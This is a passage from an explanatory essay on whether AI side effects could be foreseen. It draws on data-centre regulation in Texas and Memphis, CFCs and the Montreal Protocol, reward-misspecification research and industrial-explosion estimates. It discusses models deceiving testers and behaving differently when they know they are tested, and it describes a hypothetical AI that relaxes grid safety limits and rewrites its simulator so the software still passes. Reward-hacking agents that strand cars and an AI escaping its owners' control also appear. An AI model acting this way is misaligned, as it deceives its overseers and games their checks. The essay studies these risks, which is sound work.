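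The argument's supporters acknowledge its limits. They leave out military AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He said one reason companies still hesitate to hand work over to AI is that accuracy rose dramatically across about two years of new models, but reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

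He also rejected the starting point of the production web, a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He argued that such a world would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, whether or not the systems were aligned, so people should refuse to let it happen. That may be good advice, but people might not follow it if their competitors don't.

### Understanding people and caring about them

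The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the scenarios are self-contradictory. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he ridicules the idea of an AI that is clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see what its makers meant. He counts inferring what a speaker wants from context and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, so by his definition an AI that suffocated everyone to fix the oceans would not be intelligent enough to take over the world.

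Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A superintelligence would know what its makers meant, he wrote, but would act on that knowledge only if its goals referred to it. The machine that repairs the oceans might predict the loss of oxygen more accurately than any human scientist and still choose the same plan, because oxygen isn't part of its score. Similarly, people who use contraception understand that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, but this doesn't make them want more children.

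Bensinger's reply shows that there is no contradiction, but not that such a machine is likely. It predates large language models, which learn a lot about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions. That training can draw on what the model has already learned, which should make it easier to get a machine to do what people really want, though current models don't always act on what they have learned about people's wishes.

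The reply also weakens the argument from early tests. Tests will catch a robot that doesn't know stealing is wrong, but one that knows and doesn't care might also know that it is being tested, and pay for the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". Testers can look for deception by examining a system's internals and by using other AI systems. This works as long as their methods improve at least as fast as the system's ability to deceive them.

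### What a small trial can miss

An honest trial would miss some side effects, because they don't occur at a small scale. The AI in the invented city needed an extra 5 megawatts to deliver 20,000 more parcels. A trial with 200 parcels would need 50 kilowatts, about as much as 50 homes use, and the system would deliver them on time without anyone losing power.

A real example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports the same point. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing were partly based on judgements doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why careful organisations adopt AI slowly, but these hospitals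 had already adopted the tool.

When trials miss a harm, people depend on institutions to notice it later, and the two researchers are less confident about that. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, but admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this requires. They also note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an AI that had escaped its owners' control.

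The boom in AI data centres is a partial test of these institutions. People made all the decisions in the cases below, so the cases show how well institutions cope with fast builders but not how an AI would behave.

### The queue for power in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas power grid until regulators had audited them. Developers have to disclose their financing, ownership, expected power and water use, and plans for managing noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

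Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) compares this with the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July. Many of the roughly 1,800 projects will never be built, since a place in the queue doesn't oblige anyone to build. Still, the state noticed the problem before most of the projects existed, and its legislature had already passed a law in 2025 to prepare for large new users of electricity.

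The regulators knew little about these projects. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that they had asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. The pause gave the state a way to make the others answer, because firms have to request a connection.

Governor Abbott's order pausing data center interconnections in Texas doesn't apply to every project. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that about 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and that projects with their own power supply may also escape the order. Nobody knew how long the audits would take. The state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". Eleven days after the order, *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that key details were still missing and that policy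 watchers doubted the audits would do much to curb growth.

Politics helped bring about the pause. Abbott had called Texas the epicentre of AI less than a year earlier, but he was now running for re-election against an opponent who attacked him over data centres. By the later stages of Critch and Tsimerman's story, voters have lost this kind of influence.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

The exemption for on-site power matters because a data centre can bring its own gas turbines. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes this as a remaining workaround that puts generators near rural communities. Elon Musk's xAI had already done much the same in Memphis, Tennessee.

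In the summer of 2024, xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a former factory in Memphis. The company says the centre took 122 days to build and another 92 to double in size. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. Most residents of nearby neighbourhoods are Black, and they already lived with heavy industrial pollution.

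In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs showing 35. Thermal images suggested that nearly all were running. Local officials had held that turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year. In July 2025, after the civil-rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

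How much harm the turbines did is still disputed. The city tested the air in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of pollution, but critics objected that it hadn't measured ozone, the main component of smog. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule making clear that portable turbines like these need permits. By then xAI had installed more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and in March 2026 Mississippi regulators approved 41 there.

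Residents and their lawyers had to photograph the site from the air to discover the extent of the problem, most of a year after the turbines arrived. The permit took about six months from application to approval, and Colossus had doubled in half that time.

### Applications for data centres in orbit

At the end of January 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI a few days later, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres. About 15,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time. The start-up Starcloud applied for 88,000 satellites, and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin for 51,600.

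The FCC opened SpaceX's application to public comment within days. Astronomers objected that the satellites would spoil their observations, and Amazon, a competitor in satellite internet, asked the FCC to reject the application because it lacked basic details. All this happened before SpaceX had launched any of the fleet, because a satellite operator needs a licence to use radio frequencies.

But the FCC mainly exists to prevent radio interference. It also has rules about space debris, but it has long exempted most satellites from environmental review, and no agency has the job of protecting sunlight. That hardly matters for a million satellites, which would shade a negligible part of the Earth. But if later fleets were large enough to dim the sky, the current approval process includes no check for this.

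### Chemicals that passed every early test

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused a harm that small trials could not have revealed. The chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated one of these gases in 1930 by inhaling it and blowing out a candle, which showed that it was neither toxic nor flammable. It was far safer than the refrigerants then in use. For the next four decades, companies put CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans without anyone realising that the gases damaged the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

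Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty has cut production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99%. When scientists found in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

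The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, is probably the best precedent for this view. The harm was global and invisible, and every sale was legal. Recovery is still slow, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A 2022 UN assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 condition around 2066. The treaty also had advantages that a machine economy might lack. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and their managers needed the ozone layer as much as anyone else.

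### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks from AI would lead to catastrophe by late 2030. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in losses. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

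The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies take no new measures. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm. Misaligned goals were not among the five, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%, so their estimate was somewhere between 5% and 10%. That range may understate the danger, because misaligned systems could also cause harm that is counted under "dangerous capabilities", which was one of the five.

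These figures are less alarming than they sound. A catastrophe in this sense needn't kill many people, since a severe hurricane can cause \$100 billion in losses. Environmental harm in this list mostly means the energy and materials that AI systems use, which is closer to the turbines in Memphis than to a Dyson swarm. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the numbers summarise beliefs, and that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

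The results only partly support the optimists. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the experts were more worried about several familiar problems, such as inequality and concentrated power, than about misaligned goals. But they didn't expect practical safeguards to make any of the risks negligible. They also judged the public to be among the most vulnerable but assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments, a split typical of externalities.

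### How much a harm can grow before people act

If a harm doubles every $D$ years and institutions take $T$ years to act, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

$$2^{T/D}.$$

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. In that time, a harm that doubled every seven years would grow 3.6-fold, which a treaty could still reverse, while one that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold. In Memphis, the county issued the permit about 13 months after the first turbines, by which time a harm that doubled every month would also have grown about 8,000-fold.

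Institutions have therefore coped with harms that grow over years or decades, even when they noticed them late. They have coped with faster builders mainly where the builder needed approval first. Texas could hold back 474 gigawatts of requests with one letter because the developers needed the grid, however quickly they could build. In Memphis, xAI supplied its own power, and regulators took a year to catch up.

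A company whose robots made its solar panels and built its power plants on its own land would need even less from anyone else. It would still need permits, but that requirement would limit it only if officials found out what it was doing and could stop it. The builders in these cases were all companies that courts could fine and whose managers police could arrest.

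## Can such side effects be foreseen?

Texas could hold back data centres before anyone built them because officials feared a specific harm, a shortage of electricity. An official who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect may ask the wrong questions and approve a harmful plan. Permits therefore protect people better when officials can predict what a machine will do to its surroundings.

### Goals that leave something out

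Nobody can write down everything they care about, as Russell's coffee example showed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, because both must put what they want into explicit terms, and those terms have gaps.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a gap like this leads to disaster in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several things and always prefer more of each. These things draw on shared, limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designers give the machine a proxy objective that omits at least one of these things, and never change it. The machine then keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

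If the world settles into a fixed state under these assumptions, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of these things were above that level, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The main theorem says that the machine will eventually push people's wellbeing below any given level, however low, provided the things omitted from its goal can fall far enough. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable to people. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because the more people have of one thing, the less another unit of it makes up for losing something else.

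Suppose there are 99 units of land, divided between solar power ($s$), food ($f$) and clean surroundings ($p$), and the true value to people is

$$V=\ln s+\ln f+\ln p,\qquad s+f+p=99.$$

With logarithms, doubling the land for food always adds the same amount of value, so each extra unit of land adds less than the one before. (This example meets the theorem's condition if we measure each quantity by its logarithm.) The designers forget about $p$ and tell the machine to maximise $\ln s+\ln f$. The machine converts clean land step by step and splits it equally between power and food.

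| Clean land left | Power and food, each | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 10 | 4.61 | 8.97 |
| 33 | 33 | 6.99 | 10.49 |
| 10 | 44.5 | 7.59 | 9.89 |
| 1 | 49 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| 0.01 | 49.495 | 7.80 | 3.20 |

At the start, an extra unit of land for power or food is worth nearly eight times as much as a unit of clean land, so leaving clean surroundings out of the goal looks like a sensible simplification. The machine improves people's lives until it has taken 46 of the 79 clean units. People who compare the result with the world before the machine arrived would call the project a success even after that, because true value doesn't fall below its starting point until only about 3.5 clean units are left.

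The turning point is also hard to notice. Between 40 and 25 units of clean land, true value stays within 0.05 of its peak, so even someone who could measure it directly would see almost no change. By the end, reducing clean land from 1 unit to 0.01 raises the machine's score by only 0.02 but lowers true value by about 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. As the website optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens whichever two the proxy covers.

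The theorem guarantees disaster only for a machine that never stops and a goal that nobody revises. If a law protected 33 units of clean land, the machine in the example would stop at the best possible point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly rewrite the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This requires a machine that doesn't waste resources and changes the world only a little between revisions. People can therefore make up for poor foresight by monitoring the effects, but they would have to add clean surroundings to the goal when about 33 units remain, while the score is still rising and hardly anyone is complaining.

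A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight error of this kind can have severe results. As an invented example, suppose a machine earns 100 points for achieving the goal but then needs 1,000 days before it can try again, which averages 0.1 points a day. If the designers also give it 5 points for each day it holds a large stock of electricity, it scores highest by keeping the electricity forever instead of using it to achieve the goal.

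### Plans that people would not think of

An ordinary chess player can't predict the moves of a top chess program, because anyone who could do so reliably could play just as well. But the same player can predict the result. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if one player's rating is $D$ points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A chess program rated 800 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 99%. To predict that it will win, one needs to know only its goal and that it is much better than its opponent at achieving it. Yudkowsky has often used chess to make this point about superintelligence.

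The same reasoning is much less useful for predicting side effects. If a very capable AI wants to produce cheap batteries, one can predict that there will be a lot of cheap batteries. Predicting what happens to the river is more like predicting which pieces will still be on the board when a chess game ends. Knowing who will win hardly helps, because the winner doesn't need any particular bishop to survive.

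People don't always have to predict a plan, though, because they can ask to see it. Chess programs display the moves they expect, and a weaker player can step through them and understand most of them. Reviewing a plan is generally easier than inventing it, but reviewers can miss harms they haven't thought of. In Russell's story about the oceans, the delegates check the plan only for harms they already have in mind.

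In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents find worse plans. In their best-known task, cars on a slip road try to join a simulated motorway. A neural network controls the acceleration and braking of some of the cars, while the others drive roughly as people do. The researchers wanted to keep journeys short, but they trained the network to maximise the average speed of all the cars.

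Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 cars are on the motorway and 2 are waiting. If the 2 merge and everyone drives at 22 metres per second, the average is 22. If the 2 stay where they are and the other 18 drive at 25, the average is

$$\frac{18\times25+2\times0}{20}=22.5.$$

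The score goes up, although two of the drivers never arrive.

As the researchers made the network larger, its behaviour suddenly switched from merging to blocking, and true performance dropped sharply. They tried nine flawed proxies across four tasks, the other three being pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents did worse by the true measure, and in four of those five cases the shift was sudden. Pan and colleagues concluded that extending a trend from weaker systems isn't enough to catch such failures.

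They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their choices with those of a small, trusted network. On the merging task, their detectors rated a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random good one 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No detector did well on every task.

The researchers chose the flawed proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real goals fail. The networks were also tiny by today's standards. But the experiment shows that testing a weaker system may not reveal what a stronger one will do with the same goal. One of the flawed proxies, which measured speed only near the merge, resembles the problem in Leonia. The researchers compared it with a city that monitors only its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

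*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later found that the proxy looked reasonable because average speed and short journeys go together when cars drive as people normally do. The connection breaks down in situations that human drivers hardly ever create, such as stopping indefinitely on a slip road. On the true measure, where higher is better, human-like driving scored −2,280, while an agent that pursued average speed without restraint scored −57,380. When the agent was penalised for reaching situations that are rare in human driving, it scored −1,150, better than human-like driving.

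This is a good result, but Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of penalty and reported the one that did best by the true measure. Designers who don't know what their goal leaves out couldn't choose the strength that way. The penalty would also limit a machine built to find new solutions, because it works by keeping the machine close to familiar behaviour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) takes a different approach, correcting the proxy according to whether a judge prefers the agent's behaviour or a reference driver's. The agents outperformed the reference in all four tasks, although in traffic the method was not clearly better than competing ones. Researchers still use the merging task to test defences, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

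But the judge in Hatgis-Kessell's experiments was a simulation that scored each whole run by the true measure, with some random error. A human judge would have to notice the side effects, and could easily see the cars on the slip road but not the lead in the river.

### Too many ways to fail

People can usually forbid a failure once they have seen it, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In its hypothetical example, an AI maintains a power company's software and is scored on how few outages occur and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI relaxes the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes improve its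 score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

An incompetent AI would be safe here, because it couldn't write code that anyone would accept. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for fixed goals that judge a machine only by outcomes. To make such a goal safe for a very capable machine, the designers would have to supply a minimum amount of information, of the form

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{K}{a}.$$

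Here $K$ grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and $a$ is the chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome (the highest such chance for any outcome, averaged over what the world might be like). If $a$ is one in a million, the designers need at least a million times $K$. Roughly, this is because most of the safe outcomes they name will turn out to be unattainable, so they have to name many alternatives.

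The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. That is plainly false in the real world, where every outcome without breathable air is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, arguing that the number of bits could still be enormous, but they treat each group as unrelated to the rest. How much people can foresee depends largely on how many bad outcomes they can rule out with one rule, and the theorem's assumptions exclude most of that ability.

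They also prove that a machine with a flawed goal can still do better than no machine if its capability is suitably limited. This fits the traffic results, where the restrained agent did better than both the unrestrained agent and the human-like drivers.

### Harm that comes late or adds up

In the example with 99 units of land, people feel the loss of clean surroundings immediately. Suppose instead that the machine takes one clean unit a month and people feel each loss three years later, perhaps because toxins take that long to reach their wells. After six and a half years, only one clean unit is left. People already have the power and food from 98 units, but their surroundings still feel as they did when 37 units were clean. The value they experience is

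$$2\ln 49+\ln 37\approx 11.39,$$

which is higher than the best they could ever have had without the delay. It peaked at about 11.42 only eight months earlier, so they have hardly noticed a decline. If they switched the machine off that day, the value they experience would still fall to 7.78 over the next three years.

Other harms can't be detected by examining a single case. Suppose a river can carry 100 kilograms of a solvent a day before its water becomes unsafe, and each factory releases one kilogram a day. An inspector who tests one factory finds that it releases 1% of the safe limit and approves it. Every later inspection is just as accurate and gives the same result, but because the inspectors never measure the river, they end up approving 500 factories that together release five times the limit.

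Small tests can also miss rare accidents. If a system runs for $n$ days without an accident, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of an accident on any day is below $3/n$. After 300 safe days, that chance could still be as high as 1%, so a company that installed the system at 1,000 sites could average ten accidents a day. This calculation assumes the sites are like the trial and don't affect one another. That assumption doesn't hold for the delivery vans, because they share a grid that a small trial doesn't strain.

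Longer and larger trials reduce all of these problems but don't remove them. No company would have agreed to a trial long enough to reveal what CFCs do to the ozone layer.

### Whether science could detect the danger

If experiments are too small or too dangerous, researchers can turn to theory. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) doubt that this would settle the matter. They ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to test the arguments for the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

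In their example, Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob can't find out who is right from a model in which the Moon stands still, however precise it is. A useful model can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include what Bob is worried about.

The paper lists several requirements for a model of extinction. The model can't treat concepts like "human" and "harm" as basic ingredients, because part of the worry is that they are hard to define. The machine must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, and extinction has to be a possible outcome. The model also needs at least one feature that could defeat attempts to restrain the machine, such as other agents that react to it or facts about the world that its designers don't know. Finally, a team of experts has to be able to work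 out the machine's best strategy and prove that it is best.

These requirements conflict because each feature added to the model makes the proof harder. The land example is easy to solve partly because it represents clean surroundings as just a number, so it doesn't meet the first requirement. In the traffic simulator, nobody can dismantle the road. The real world has every required feature, but nobody can solve it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real, because the alternative to using such models is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI.

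This is a fair warning against taking comfort from simple models. It applies equally to anyone who treats Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem as proof that machines will kill everyone. But researchers can study parts of the claim without proving the whole, as Kovarik and colleagues point out. One part is how much land, energy and water a machine's plan would use, which people already know how to measure.

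### Accounting for land, energy, water and emissions

A chess program can surprise its opponent with every move, but it can't move a bishop like a knight. Similarly, every physical plan needs a source of energy and materials and a place for its waste. People who can't predict the plan can still add up what goes in and what comes out.

The AI that runs a farm's pumps is a simple case. Suppose the aquifer holds 100 million cubic metres of usable water, rain adds 4 million a year and the farm pumps out 9 million. The water will last

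$$\frac{100}{9-4}=20\ \text{years}.$$

If the AI finds a cleverer way to farm that uses 14 million cubic metres, the water will last 10 years. An official can predict this without knowing which crops the AI chose or why. A single limit on pumping rules out every plan that would empty the aquifer, including plans nobody has thought of.

Accounting would also show that the delivery vans in the invented city must leave somebody without power. It wouldn't show that the AI would choose hospitals or also delay their diesel. It would miss the danger from the power company's software, because relaxing a safety limit uses no land, water or energy.

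Russell's ocean example shows how much the result of an environmental account depends on what it includes. The plan looks excellent in a typical account, which covers land, energy, water and emissions. The reaction takes place in the sea, so it needs little land and no fresh water. It might not need much energy either, and it removes gas from the air instead of emitting any.

Adding up how much of each substance the reaction uses would reveal the oxygen loss immediately. The atmosphere holds about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen, so a quarter of it is 300 trillion tonnes. That is about 600 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide that the oceans have absorbed from human activity. Anyone who saw that figure would ask where the oxygen was going, even if they had never thought of suffocation as a risk. Chemists routinely do this kind of accounting when they design a factory.

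Even with a complete account of quantities, people can miss harm from small amounts. If the reaction also released a trace of something that damaged the ozone layer, its amount would look negligible next to 300 trillion tonnes. The world's CFC emissions peaked at around a million tonnes a year, compared with about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide today. They did so much damage because a single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. People also need chemistry and biology to know what a substance does, and in 1930 nobody knew how CFCs destroy ozone.

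An account also doesn't show who bears the loss. A global total for oxygen wouldn't show that people in high mountains would suffer first, just as regional averages for travel time didn't show the traffic in towns beside the motorway.

Using the account to set limits brings back Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's problem in a milder form. A machine with limits on land, water and power would tend to use each of them up to the limit, and it would take as much as it could of anything the limits didn't cover, so the list of limits would have to be long. Impact measures, which penalise a machine for changing the world at all, are partly an attempt to avoid needing such a list.

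Still, accounting is a good reason to reject the strongest claims that side effects are unpredictable. Most of the harms in the scenarios involve a large physical quantity, such as cropland, daylight or groundwater, which people can monitor without understanding the machine. They do need honest figures, which most of the data-centre firms that Texas asked didn't supply. They also need to know how quickly the figures are changing. At this year's rate of pumping, the aquifer will last 20 years, but if the farm's robots build enough new pumps to double the pumping every year, it will be empty before the end of the fourth year.

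## How fast could machines take up land, energy and the Earth's capacity to shed heat?

The world's use of land and energy could grow as fast as the pumping on that farm if AI and robots could build more robots, factories and power plants without human labour. Researchers call this growth in physical production an industrial explosion. How soon it would threaten people depends mostly on how long production takes to double, and so far the number of robots has doubled slowly.

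### Robots in late 2026

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements in a fixed spot. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots move materials or load machines and 16% weld or solder. The federation expects yearly installations to grow about 7.5% a year, from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029.

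Humanoid robots could in principle work anywhere people do. Companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report. Some buyers wanted them only to collect data for training AI models, and carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Even so, Bank of America thinks manufacturers could deliver 90,000 this year.

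The few humanoids that do paid work have narrow jobs. The American company Figure said in late 2025 that its robots had spent about eleven months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, and that the forearms failed most often. Agility Robotics' humanoids carry plastic crates in warehouses. Both jobs involve handling the same few objects in the same place. Robots generally do much worse with unfamiliar objects, or when they have to change plans after a small mistake, such as dropping a screw.

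Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots are limited by their software rather than their hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote office job could also control a robot. That seems plausible for a single robot, but mass production may be harder. Elon Musk has said that nearly every component of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is new and has no existing supply chain.

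### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how an explosion might unfold in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide it into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and giving each worker advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, partly because many office workers would move into manual jobs.
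2. Robots replace the manual workers, and factories run without people.
3. Nanotechnology takes over from ordinary robots and factories.

They estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. Each year, American manufacturers add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. If they made only more buildings and equipment, they could double their stock of both in about two years. AI management might make the same factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

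The other estimate starts with a humanoid that costs \$100,000 and does \$240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The number of robots couldn't double that fast, because robots would also have to build the factories that make them, and rushed construction is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. The world's robots took six years to double in number the last time they did so.

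Doubling would speed up as robots got cheaper. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three, and the first three take a year each, nine doublings would take about five years. They think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, while robots would need smelters and would have to build them.

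An estimate of how much land and energy robots would take up has to cover the whole economy, because mines, smelters and data centres would need far more than the robots themselves. A humanoid uses about 1 kilowatt, so 100 million of them would use 0.1 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts), compared with the 20 TW or so that people already use.

### Binder's calculation

Binder attempts this in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. He then adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out.

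The principle is easiest to see with one industry that makes everything it needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dollar of yearly output uses up \$0.40 of materials and power, wears out \$0.08 of equipment and requires \$0.80 of equipment to be in place. If the owners reinvest the rest, the industry grows at a rate of

$$g=\frac{1-0.40-0.08}{0.80}=0.65\ \text{per year},$$

and it doubles in $\ln 2/0.65\approx1.07$ years.

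Binder looks for the mix of 398 industries that lets them all grow together as fast as possible, with none running short of what it buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum growth rate.

To remove human labour from the tables, Binder replaces every worker with computing and adds a robot for every manual worker. He assumes a robot costs \$30,000, so one that works around the clock and replaces labour at \$30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. The table shows his results for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

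| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to people instead of growth | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If factories never stopped, the doubling time with mining costs and delays would be about nine months instead of 14. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in about 1.5 years, before mining costs and delays. His estimate is therefore not very sensitive to the price of a humanoid, but it is more sensitive to energy. Quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels and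 batteries at the prices he expects in 2030, the doubling time is about 1.5 years, again not counting delays.

Today's economy couldn't immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too few machines. Machinery is 1.1% of American output now but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the switch would take if living standards never fell. Energy production can't double within the first two years, even if all the spare output goes into growth. With more realistic delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes a little over four years and the second a little over two. People would have some warning, although tens of millions of robots might exist by the end of that period.

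Later parts of the series examine how much faster growth could get. The third, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, considers how factories could change once labour is cheap, for example by removing equipment that exists only to accommodate human workers and by building cheaper machines that don't last as long. The first change alone would bring the doubling time down to about seven months with fossil fuels. With solar power it would stay near a year and a half, because today's solar farms take about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to make them.

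This energy payback time limits how fast any solar-powered economy can grow. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, the number of panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else slows production. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore proposes a panel designed to make the payback time as short as possible. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, stapled to the ground with steel and only meant to last a year. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system produces as much energy as it took to make in about 10 days. After allowing for the factories that make it and for delays in moving materials, Binder concludes that energy production could double in ten days to a month.

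This is a limit on how fast energy could grow, and he doesn't forecast that the economy would keep up. Robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains, which he thinks could be slower. The design also depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only a few hundred hours.

The system's solar cells contain lead. By Binder's figures, a system producing 18 TW would need about 1.1 million tonnes of it, spread over the countryside in plastic film that wears out every year. Someone would have to collect and recycle nearly all of the film to keep the lead out of soil and rivers. A machine whose only goal was growth would do this only if recycled lead was cheaper than new lead. Lead escaping from the film would be the same kind of harm as the battery factories' pollution, but over a much larger area.

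### Land

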